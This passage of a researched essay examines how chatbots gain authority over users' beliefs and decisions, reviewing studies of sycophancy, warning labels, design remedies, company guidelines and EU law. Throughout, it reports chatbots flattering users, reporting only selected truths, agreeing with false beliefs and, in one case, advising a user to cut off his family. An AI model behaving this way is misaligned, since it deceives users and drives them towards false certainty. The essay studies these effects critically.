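Each report multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5 (0.6/0.4). Twelve more reports for the false claim than against it are therefore enough to raise her confidence in it from 50 to over 99 per cent, the point that Chandra and colleagues call a catastrophic spiral. They simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy. Spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot. Spirals were significantly more common when one reply in ten was sycophantic, and happened in half of conversations when every reply was.

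Sycophancy is worse than ordinary error because it reinforces itself. One report that vaccines are dangerous raises the user's confidence that they are from 50 to 60 per cent. She is then more likely to voice that opinion in the next round, and the chatbot is more likely to support it. Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that made up evidence at random, without regard to the user's opinion, and it caused fewer spirals.

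The term "ideal Bayesian" is somewhat generous, because this user reasons perfectly but from the false assumption that the chatbot is impartial. She also has no other source to consult, such as a doctor, newspaper or relative. Most real users do, although Torres cut ties with his family on his chatbot's advice.

### What warnings can fix

Chandra and colleagues then simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may flatter her and works out how often it does so as they talk. Spirals became much rarer at every level of sycophancy. When most replies were sycophantic, she quickly noticed and learned to discount them. The risk was clearly higher than with an impartial chatbot only when between 10 and 50 per cent of replies were sycophantic, which was enough to mislead her but too few for her to notice the pattern.

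The remaining risk must be small for someone with an accurate picture of her source, because she will be wrong about only one in a hundred of the claims she is 99 per cent sure of. If she starts out 50 per cent sure of a false claim, her chance of ever becoming 99 per cent sure of it is at most 1 in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she thought possible. But Chandra and colleagues point out that even a tenth of a per cent of a billion users is a million people.

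Preventing the chatbot from making things up also reduced spirals but didn't eliminate them, because it could still choose which truths to report. For the user who had been on her guard from the start, a chatbot that reported only selected truths did more damage than one that invented evidence. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selection is harder to detect.

Real warnings tell people much less than the simulated one, which describes the chatbot's strategy exactly. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner lowered their trust in the chatbot and their sense that it was objective by 0.11 to 0.18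 standard deviations, but it did not detectably change how right they thought they had been or how willing they were to make amends.

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see a chatbot but not how it influences them. That contrast is uncertain, because the two effects were similar in size. The two versions of the warning lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations and people's sense of being in the right by an estimated 0.08 and 0.09, though the true effect on the latter could be anywhere from zero to 0.20. It is safer to conclude that a warning banner has very little effect on either.

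More specific warnings may work better. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that exposes a chatbot's manipulative tactics to the user. The interface cut the average shift towards the belief the chatbot promoted from 15.3 points to 3.3. But people's confidence in their final belief rose by about 11 points with or without it.

### Flattery and certainty

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, argue that flattery makes people more certain without bringing them closer to the truth. Suppose a user gives a false hypothesis, A, a 60 per cent chance and the true one, B, 40 per cent. A certain kind of example would turn up 75 per cent of the time if A were true and 25 per cent of the time if B were true. An honest source takes its examples from the real world, where B is true, so a single example would lower the user's confidence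 in A from 60 to 45 per cent on average.

A flattering source first hears which hypothesis she favours, which will be A six times out of ten, and then produces an example as if that hypothesis were true. Her confidence in A rises to 82 per cent if the example fits A and falls to 33 per cent if it doesn't. The chances of these outcomes are 55 and 45 per cent, so the average is 0.55 × 82 + 0.45 × 33, which is 60 again. Batista and Griffiths prove that this holds in general:

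average of P(A | example) = P(A)

But each user's experience differs from the average. A user who keeps naming A will keep getting examples that fit A, until she is almost certain of A.

They tested this on 557 people with a number game. Players saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had to guess the rule behind it, which was that all the numbers are even. People tend to guess something narrower, such as "goes up by two". Over three rounds, GPT-5.1 showed the players more sequences that fitted the true rule. The table shows how often players found the rule and how their confidence in their guess changed, on a scale from 0 to 100.

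| How the chatbot chose its sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the player's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Without special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To contradict the player's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| From a random list | 29.5% | −56.8 |

With the ordinary chatbot, 94 per cent of players ended with a wrong answer, yet average confidence rose. The chatbot could raise their confidence just by choosing examples that suited their guess, without telling them anything false or praising them. The results for confidence are stronger than those for discovery, where the gap between 8.4 and 14.1 per cent could be chance. But more players dropped out of the random-list group before giving a final confidence rating, which may have distorted its result.

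Rathje and colleagues found a similar pattern in political conversations. Their paper, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, while a disagreeable chatbot had the opposite effect. One-sided facts, rather than validation, made people more certain, though validation explained why they enjoyed the conversation.

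Naveed and Fain found less evidence that flattery affects confidence. They had 200 people discuss three policies, such as a four-day working week, with a flattering, an ordinary or an objective version of GPT-5.4-mini. Participants' confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, with no detectable difference between versions. Confidence fell in 14 per cent of discussions with the objective version and 4 per cent with the ordinary one, but the overall test for such falls was borderline (p = 0.056). The ordinary version may already have been so agreeable that extra flattery had little effect.

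In the experiment closest to the woman's situation, Cheng, Lee and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their past with a chatbot. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to a flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right than those who talked to a more critical one. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. Everyone in the experiment used a chatbot, so it can't show how much of the difference came from flattery raising people's conviction and how much from criticism lowering it.

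People in Rathje's experiments also trusted sycophantic chatbots more, seeing them as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. But 17 of the 20 fortune-telling users whom Lin and colleagues interviewed noticed that the chatbot was catering to them. Two interviewees said they expected or welcomed this, while two others wanted a neutral tone because it would make the reading more credible.

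A user who doesn't notice that a chatbot is flattering her can come to trust it by sound reasoning. In the model from Collins and colleagues, a source is either fully reliable or no better than a coin flip. A user who gives a chatbot a 40 per cent chance of being reliable therefore expects it to be right 70 per cent of the time. If it agrees with something she is 80 per cent sure of, her odds that it is reliable go up by a factor of 1.6, because a reliable source would agree 80 per cent of the time and a coin flip 50 per cent. After it has agreed with five such opinions on unrelated subjects, she should give it an 87 per cent chance of being reliable and expect it to be right 94 per cent of the time. If she then asks about something on which she has no opinion, such as whether her boyfriend has lost interest, she will believe almost any answer it gives.

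## Whether designers can raise or lower a chatbot's authority

Companies choose a chatbot's name, how they describe it, the style of its replies and whether users have to think before seeing a reply. Any of these choices might change how much authority users grant the chatbot, though companies can't dictate how much people believe it. Whether a change helps users depends on how reliable the chatbot is, since people can trust a reliable source too little as well as an unreliable one too much.

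### A moral adviser named after an oracle

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, put a program called Delphi on a public website, Ask Delphi. Visitors typed in an action and got a short verdict, such as "It's wrong" or "It's okay". Its makers had trained it on about 1.7 million examples of people's moral judgements, combined from several earlier collections. Delphi could take some account of context. For example, it rated killing a bear as wrong but killing a bear to save your child as okay.

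Delphi's makers described the program in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021). A critical reply, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), quotes them as calling it a model of "descriptive ethics", meaning that it captured how people judge everyday actions. They did not claim that its judgments were morally true, and they put a notice on the site that nobody should use its output as advice.

But the design suggested that the program was an authority. Its makers had named it Delphi, after the Greek oracle, and it gave verdicts on request, mostly without reasons. "Most people we asked would disapprove" and "It's wrong" could rest on the same data, but only the first sounds like a survey result. *A Word on Machine Ethics* argues that a program which produces moral judgements can't avoid creating and reinforcing norms, whatever its makers intend. It adds that Delphi's makers called the last stage of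 a machine ethics system "Judge".

This seems a fair criticism of the design, but it doesn't show that visitors believed the verdicts. Many of them came to catch the program out and succeeded. In one widely shared reply, it rated genocide as acceptable as long as it made everybody happy. Nobody gave the same program a duller name to see whether people would believe it less, so we don't know how much the name mattered.

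### Describing the same chatbot differently

Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues ran that kind of test in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI* (2023), but varied the chatbot's supposed motives instead of its name. They had 310 people talk to a chatbot for mental health support. Beforehand, some participants read that it cared about them, some that it was manipulative and some that it had no motives. Regardless of the description, each participant got either GPT-3 or a much simpler program modelled on ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s.

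People who had read that the chatbot was caring rated it as more trustworthy, empathetic and effective. The effect was stronger with GPT-3, probably because it could respond to the user's mood. People who expected kindness tended to write more warmly and got warmer replies, which seemed to confirm the description. About nine in ten of those who had read that the chatbot was caring came to believe it, compared with fewer than half of those who had read that it was manipulative.

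The charisma view predicts that a reputation for caring will raise trust, but the experiment measured people's opinions of the chatbot, not whether they believed its specific claims. The best evidence on belief is DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, in which a warning that ChatGPT favoured the opposing political party cut its influence by about a quarter. Describing a chatbot can apparently lower its authority too, if the description gives people a specific reason to be suspicious.

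Vaguer discouragement seems to have little effect. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes research on placebo effects, in which people's expectations of an AI system change how they perform. In *The placebo effect of artificial intelligence in human–computer interaction* (2022), Kosch, Welsch and colleagues had people solve word puzzles, some of them supposedly with help from an adaptive AI. There was no AI. Those who believed they had help expected to do better, and still thought so after finishing. In a later experiment on telling letters apart, Kloft and colleagues told some people that the AI would make them perform worse, and even they expected to do well. (There was no AI in that experiment either.)

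These people were judging their own prospects rather than an answer, so the studies are only loosely relevant to oracles. But they suggest that many people already have a high opinion of AI that a sentence or two won't lower. A company may therefore find it easier to raise its chatbot's authority by describing it favourably than to lower it.

If advertising convinces a user that a chatbot is more reliable than it is, she will be too sure of what it tells her. In the earlier Bayes' theorem example, the error was as large as 39 points.

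Making the chatbot itself warmer may be worse, because it can affect the chatbot's accuracy as well as the impression it makes. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained several language models to be warmer and found that the warm versions made more mistakes and agreed more readily with users' false beliefs. If warmth also increases trust, as the charisma view predicts, users would trust the warmer chatbot more even though it was less reliable.

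### Three weeks with a biased chatbot

The way a chatbot replies may also affect what people ask it next. Cheng and colleagues examined this using a three-week experiment that a partly overlapping team had designed to study sycophancy. A census-representative sample of 1,015 people in the US regularly used one of three chatbots. One affirmed what they said, one challenged it, and a balanced one did neither. Cheng and colleagues sorted the 95,405 messages these people sent, using the same typology they had applied to chat logs.

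| Chatbot | Share of messages that were oracle use | Correlation of that share with time |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 5.4% | 0.62 (p = 0.03) |
| Challenging | 5.5% | 0.55 (p = 0.06) |
| Balanced | 4.4% | 0.40 (p = 0.19) |

Requests for a verdict differed by about a quarter between the biased chatbots and the balanced one, and the gap is very unlikely to be chance. It is still small in absolute terms, because participants sent only 94 messages each on average, and a biased chatbot drew roughly one extra request per person in three weeks.

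The trends over time are less certain. The rise in oracle use was statistically significant with the sycophantic chatbot (a correlation of 0.62) but not with the balanced one (0.40). That doesn't show that oracle use rose faster with the sycophantic chatbot. Judging by the p-values, each correlation was calculated from about a dozen time points, which is too few to distinguish the two.

Surprisingly, the challenging chatbot drew as many oracle questions as the flattering one. If people wanted a chatbot's verdict mainly because it made them feel good, we would expect them to ask the challenging one less often. Both chatbots took sides, and Cheng and colleagues found that both gave more oracular replies than the balanced chatbot. People may simply have learned that these chatbots would give judgements, and so asked for more of them.

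Users' requests support this. Users of the challenging chatbot increasingly asked whether something was right or reasonable, the kind of judgement it tended to volunteer. Users of the flattering one increasingly asked it to interpret themselves and other people. The original experiment found that the flattering chatbot made people feel most understood, so charisma may explain a little of the second pattern. But the data cover only what people asked, so they can't show whether anyone believed the flattering chatbot more.

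### Teaching a chatbot to hand the question back

If oracular replies invite oracle questions, designers might reduce both by changing the replies. Cheng and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. If someone asks whether to do a PhD, a reply that advises her to do one is oracular, even if it gives evidence. A non-oracular reply could instead tell her what PhD programmes involve, or help her think about what she wants from one.

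The researchers' simpler remedy adds a line to the user's message stating that she wants to work the matter out for herself, wants a fast answer, or wants to learn, depending on the version. They also tried having the model choose among these three goals first and then reply accordingly.

The self-discovery line consistently made replies less oracular, the learning line made them slightly less oracular, and the fast-answer line made them more oracular. When the models could choose, three commercial models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet) classified the user as wanting a fast answer in 49 to 58 per cent of cases. Four small models with downloadable weights did so in at most 8 per cent. Just asking a model to think about the user's long-term goals had no significant effect, so the instruction apparently has to be specific.

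The other remedy changes the model itself, through a method called direct preference optimisation:

1. The researchers collected 8,529 messages to which a chatbot had given an oracular reply, and set aside about a fifth of them for checking and testing.
2. For each of the other 6,821, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a less oracular reply.
3. They marked the new reply as preferred and the original as rejected.
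4. They adjusted the four small models to make the preferred replies likelier and the rejected ones less likely.

In its standard form, the method does the last step by minimising this quantity over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ(β × [gain of preferred reply − gain of rejected reply])

A reply's gain is the logarithm of how many times likelier the adjusted model is to write it than the original model was. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may drift from the original. Before training, both gains are 0, so σ is 0.5. Suppose β is 0.1, and training makes the preferred reply 100 times likelier and the rejected one 100 times less likely. The bracket is then about 9.2, σ rises to 0.72 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.33. (A factor of 100 is less dramatic than it sounds, because any particular reply of a few hundred words is extremely improbable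 to begin with.)

This training reduced oracular replies about as much as the self-discovery line did. Companies could presumably apply it to their own large models, but the researchers could not because they had no access to the weights. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the example replies and was also the main judge of whether the training worked, which may have favoured Gemini's version of a non-oracular answer. Its judgements agreed reasonably well with those of two human annotators and two other models.

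### What the remedies cost

The models that became least oracular also got the lowest quality scores from a reward model, a program that predicts how highly people would rate a reply. Cheng and colleagues think the low scores partly reflect a fault in the scoring. The retrained models asked more clarifying questions, which are less immediately helpful than answers. Developers use similar scores in training, so they may be unintentionally making chatbots more oracular.

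Some of the loss is real, though they are right that part of it is an illusion. Under the typology, "Write a text telling her I can't make it" is oracle use. A user who asks for that and gets a question about feelings has received worse service.

The researchers also recruited 200 raters and kept 198. Each rater saw ten pairs of replies, with one reply in each pair from an original model and the other from its retrained version. One group picked the reply they would prefer, and chose the less oracular one 46 per cent of the time. A separate group picked the reply they would want if they were trying to think the matter through and reach their own view, and chose the less oracular one 53 per cent of the time.

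Both results are close to an even split. The second is also only borderline significant (p = 0.048), and the test seems to have treated about 1,980 choices as independent although each person made ten of them. The second group's instruction practically described the less oracular reply, yet they still chose the other one almost half the time. Perhaps many of the retrained replies weren't much help with reasoning either. People may also find it easier to form their own view when they have someone else's to react to, as with the coin flip.

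Neither remedy has been tested on people making real decisions, so we don't know whether the new replies would change what users believe or how much authority they grant the chatbot. A less oracular chatbot might even be more influential in some ways. If the woman asks whether to leave her boyfriend and gets five considerations, she may take them for the complete list. Any such list is a selection, and Chandra and colleagues' simulations suggest that a source can mislead a wary user by choosing which truths to report.

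### Hedges, disclaimers and thinking first

A chatbot can also claim less authority by expressing doubt, but whether this helps depends on which answers it hedges. Suppose a chatbot gets 75 out of 100 answers right. It states 70 of them confidently, of which 60 are right, and hedges on the other 30, of which 15 are right. If its user looks up only the 30 hedged answers and always finds the truth, she will have 90 right answers. If it hedged on all 100, she wouldn't know which ones to check.

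People seem to respond to well-placed hedges. Steyvers and colleagues found that participants overestimated how accurate chatbots were. When the researchers rewrote the models' explanations so that the wording matched the probability each model had computed for its answer, people's estimates came closer to the models' actual accuracy, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

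The wording also matters. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine hedged in the first person, as in the title, people agreed with it less and got more answers right. An impersonal hedge like "It's not clear, but…" had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

A general disclaimer, like a hedge on every answer, warns a user that the chatbot makes mistakes, which she probably knows, but doesn't help her tell which answers are wrong. That may be why the banner about sycophancy that Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues tested had so little effect, and why Skitka's students didn't benefit from seeing the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

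In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) tested several changes to a language model's advice. They gave 400 people difficult logic questions or estimation tasks. Participants answered alone, saw the advice and then answered again. Some of the advice carried a disclaimer, some had its uncertain parts highlighted, and some left the final answer for the reader to work out. These changes made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but generally didn't improve their ability to follow good advice while rejecting bad. The version without a final answer resembles the replies that Cheng and colleagues recommend, so the result is discouraging for their recommendation, at least on questions that have a right answer.

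Designers can also make people think before they see any advice. In *To trust or to think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such "cognitive forcing" designs with 199 people who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Depending on the design, participants had to commit to an answer first, wait for the AI's suggestion, or click to see it. Compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation, the designs reduced but did not eliminate people's tendency to follow wrong suggestions. They mostly helped people who enjoy thinking hard, who may need the help least. Participants also gave the most effective designs the worst ratings.

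Committing to an answer first may help less on moral questions, where Wolff found that people often abandoned their first decision when the advice opposed it.

Where the user records her first view also matters if the chatbot flatters. If the woman tells ChatGPT that she is leaning towards leaving and then asks for its opinion, she has given it a view to agree with. She would do better to write her answer on paper first and keep it out of the chat.

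Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues tested a different design in *AI, help me think—but for myself* (2025), a small study of investment decisions. One AI system made recommendations, while another commented on reasoning that the participant had already written down. The second fitted better into people's own thinking, but the first took less effort and gave them more new ideas. All these designs seem to require more effort from users in exchange for more independence, and a person who came to a chatbot to avoid the effort of deciding will probably choose a rival that requires less.

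### What the companies have promised

AI companies currently make most of the decisions about how much their chatbots should encourage deference. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) announced a revision of the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. One of the revised Spec's five basic values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

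In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which describes an earlier version, OpenAI already said it wanted its models to "empower users to make their own best decisions" and not to steer them with an agenda. The new version gives more detail on what a model should do when a user seems to be making a mistake. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage about someone who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility and help her reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made, because that would be "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse".

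In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic accepts the kinds of reliance on a chatbot that a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, so Claude can just supply it. If the person has said that she wants to improve her skills, Claude should respond differently. Anthropic also wants Claude to avoid flattery and to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is.

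Elsewhere in the document, Anthropic wants Claude to be wary of promoting its own views and to respect people's right to reach conclusions by their own reasoning. It doesn't object to people trusting Claude on matters they can't check, as they might trust a doctor or an encyclopedia, provided their trust is sensitive to how reliable Claude is. Anthropic's goal is close to the kind of trust that the earned-trust view describes.

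The two companies differ less than these passages might suggest. Anthropic's test requires Claude to estimate what a user would endorse, and OpenAI warns its models not to act on that sort of guess. But Anthropic also warns Claude against assuming too much about what people "really" want, and tells it to ask when a request is unclear. Both companies reject flattery and paternalism, and neither forbids a chatbot to give its opinion. Mowshowitz thinks their methods differ, with OpenAI relying on rules of action and Anthropic on character.

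Neither approach settles what to tell the woman. Whether she would endorse getting a verdict might depend on how it turned out, so there may be no clear answer to what she would endorse on reflection. Her case is hard, and Mowshowitz complains that many of OpenAI's new examples are too easy to teach a model what to do in hard cases.

Users also have some say. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company doesn't want its models to disobey people based on the company's own view of what is good for society, since OpenAI would then be judging moral questions for everyone. The new guidance on agency consists of defaults, according to Newsroom America. Someone who writes "No lists, just tell me what to do" can therefore presumably get an answer.

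Models may not behave as their developers' published guidelines intend. OpenAI said its current models did not yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to a Chinese news report, *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (凤凰网, 2026). Anthropic likewise acknowledges that Claude may fall short of its constitution. Commercial pressure also works against both documents. If users even slightly prefer oracular replies, and companies train on those preferences, the training will tend to counteract the guidelines.

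### Automation bias in European law

The European Union's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system automatically or too much. Article 14 requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of this tendency, understand the systems' limits, interpret their output, and disregard or override it.

The high-risk category covers uses such as screening job applicants, deciding who gets credit and assessing evidence in criminal cases. The rules for this category were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most such uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products like medical devices.

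Even then, Article 14 will do little about oracle use, because the law mainly covers people who make decisions about others. It would apply to a recruiter who uses software to rank job candidates, but not to a candidate who asks ChatGPT whether to take the job. People remain free to defer to a chatbot about their own lives.

Knowing about automation bias is also fairly weak protection, since teaching Skitka's students about it prevented only some of their errors. Being able to override a system may protect users more, as long as they have some independent way to tell when it is wrong.

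### Whether a direct answer respects the user

The best argument for direct answers is that adults are entitled to ask for an opinion and get one. If the woman asks a friend whether she should leave and he replies "What do you think?", she may reasonably feel that he is avoiding the question. A chatbot that could give a useful answer but leads her through the pros and cons instead overrides her request for an opinion and makes her do the deliberating. Its list of pros and cons may also be slanted, which would make it less open than a stated opinion and harder for her to argue with.

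Sometimes a neutral reply would be bad. A user whose boyfriend has threatened her needs to hear that she is in danger and where she can get help. A balanced list of considerations might lead her to think that staying is as sensible as leaving.

One argument against directness is that a chatbot gets only the user's side of the story and tends to agree with it. A confident verdict therefore sounds like much stronger evidence than it is. A friend's opinion may be biased too, but the user knows the friend's biases and has probably seen him be wrong.

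Cheng and colleagues also worry that a chatbot that gives odd relationship advice could push millions of couples in the same direction, far more than a friend giving the same advice could mislead. The chatbot's maker would gain a great deal of influence over people's values, whether or not it wanted any. They fear too that people who always get a verdict will lose practice at living with uncertainty and making up their own minds. That is plausible, but their study wasn't designed to measure it.

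Users are divided. Of the 52 people who donated their chat histories, 24 said after seeing the analysis of their messages that they wanted an equal balance between direction and support for their own judgement. Another 22 leaned towards help in reaching their own conclusions, and only six leaned towards being told what to do. Twenty-five thought they used AI about the right amount, 23 thought they used it more than they would like, and four thought they used it less. The analysis may have made oracle use look bad, so the figures probably overstate the demand for a less direct chatbot. The raters who simply picked the reply they liked leaned slightly towards more direct replies.

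Much of the disagreement goes away if directness depends on the question. When the woman asks about her deposit, a chatbot with a good record on tenancy law should tell her what the law is and hedge only where it is unsure. Making her discover it for herself has little benefit. When she asks about her boyfriend, it can still be direct about the parts it has grounds for. It might tell her that if he has kept reading her messages after she asked him to stop, that is a good reason to leave, and that it has only her account. A conditional answer like this would give her an opinion to argue with and leave her to judge whether the condition is true, which she can do much better than the chatbot can. None of the experiments above tested such answers.
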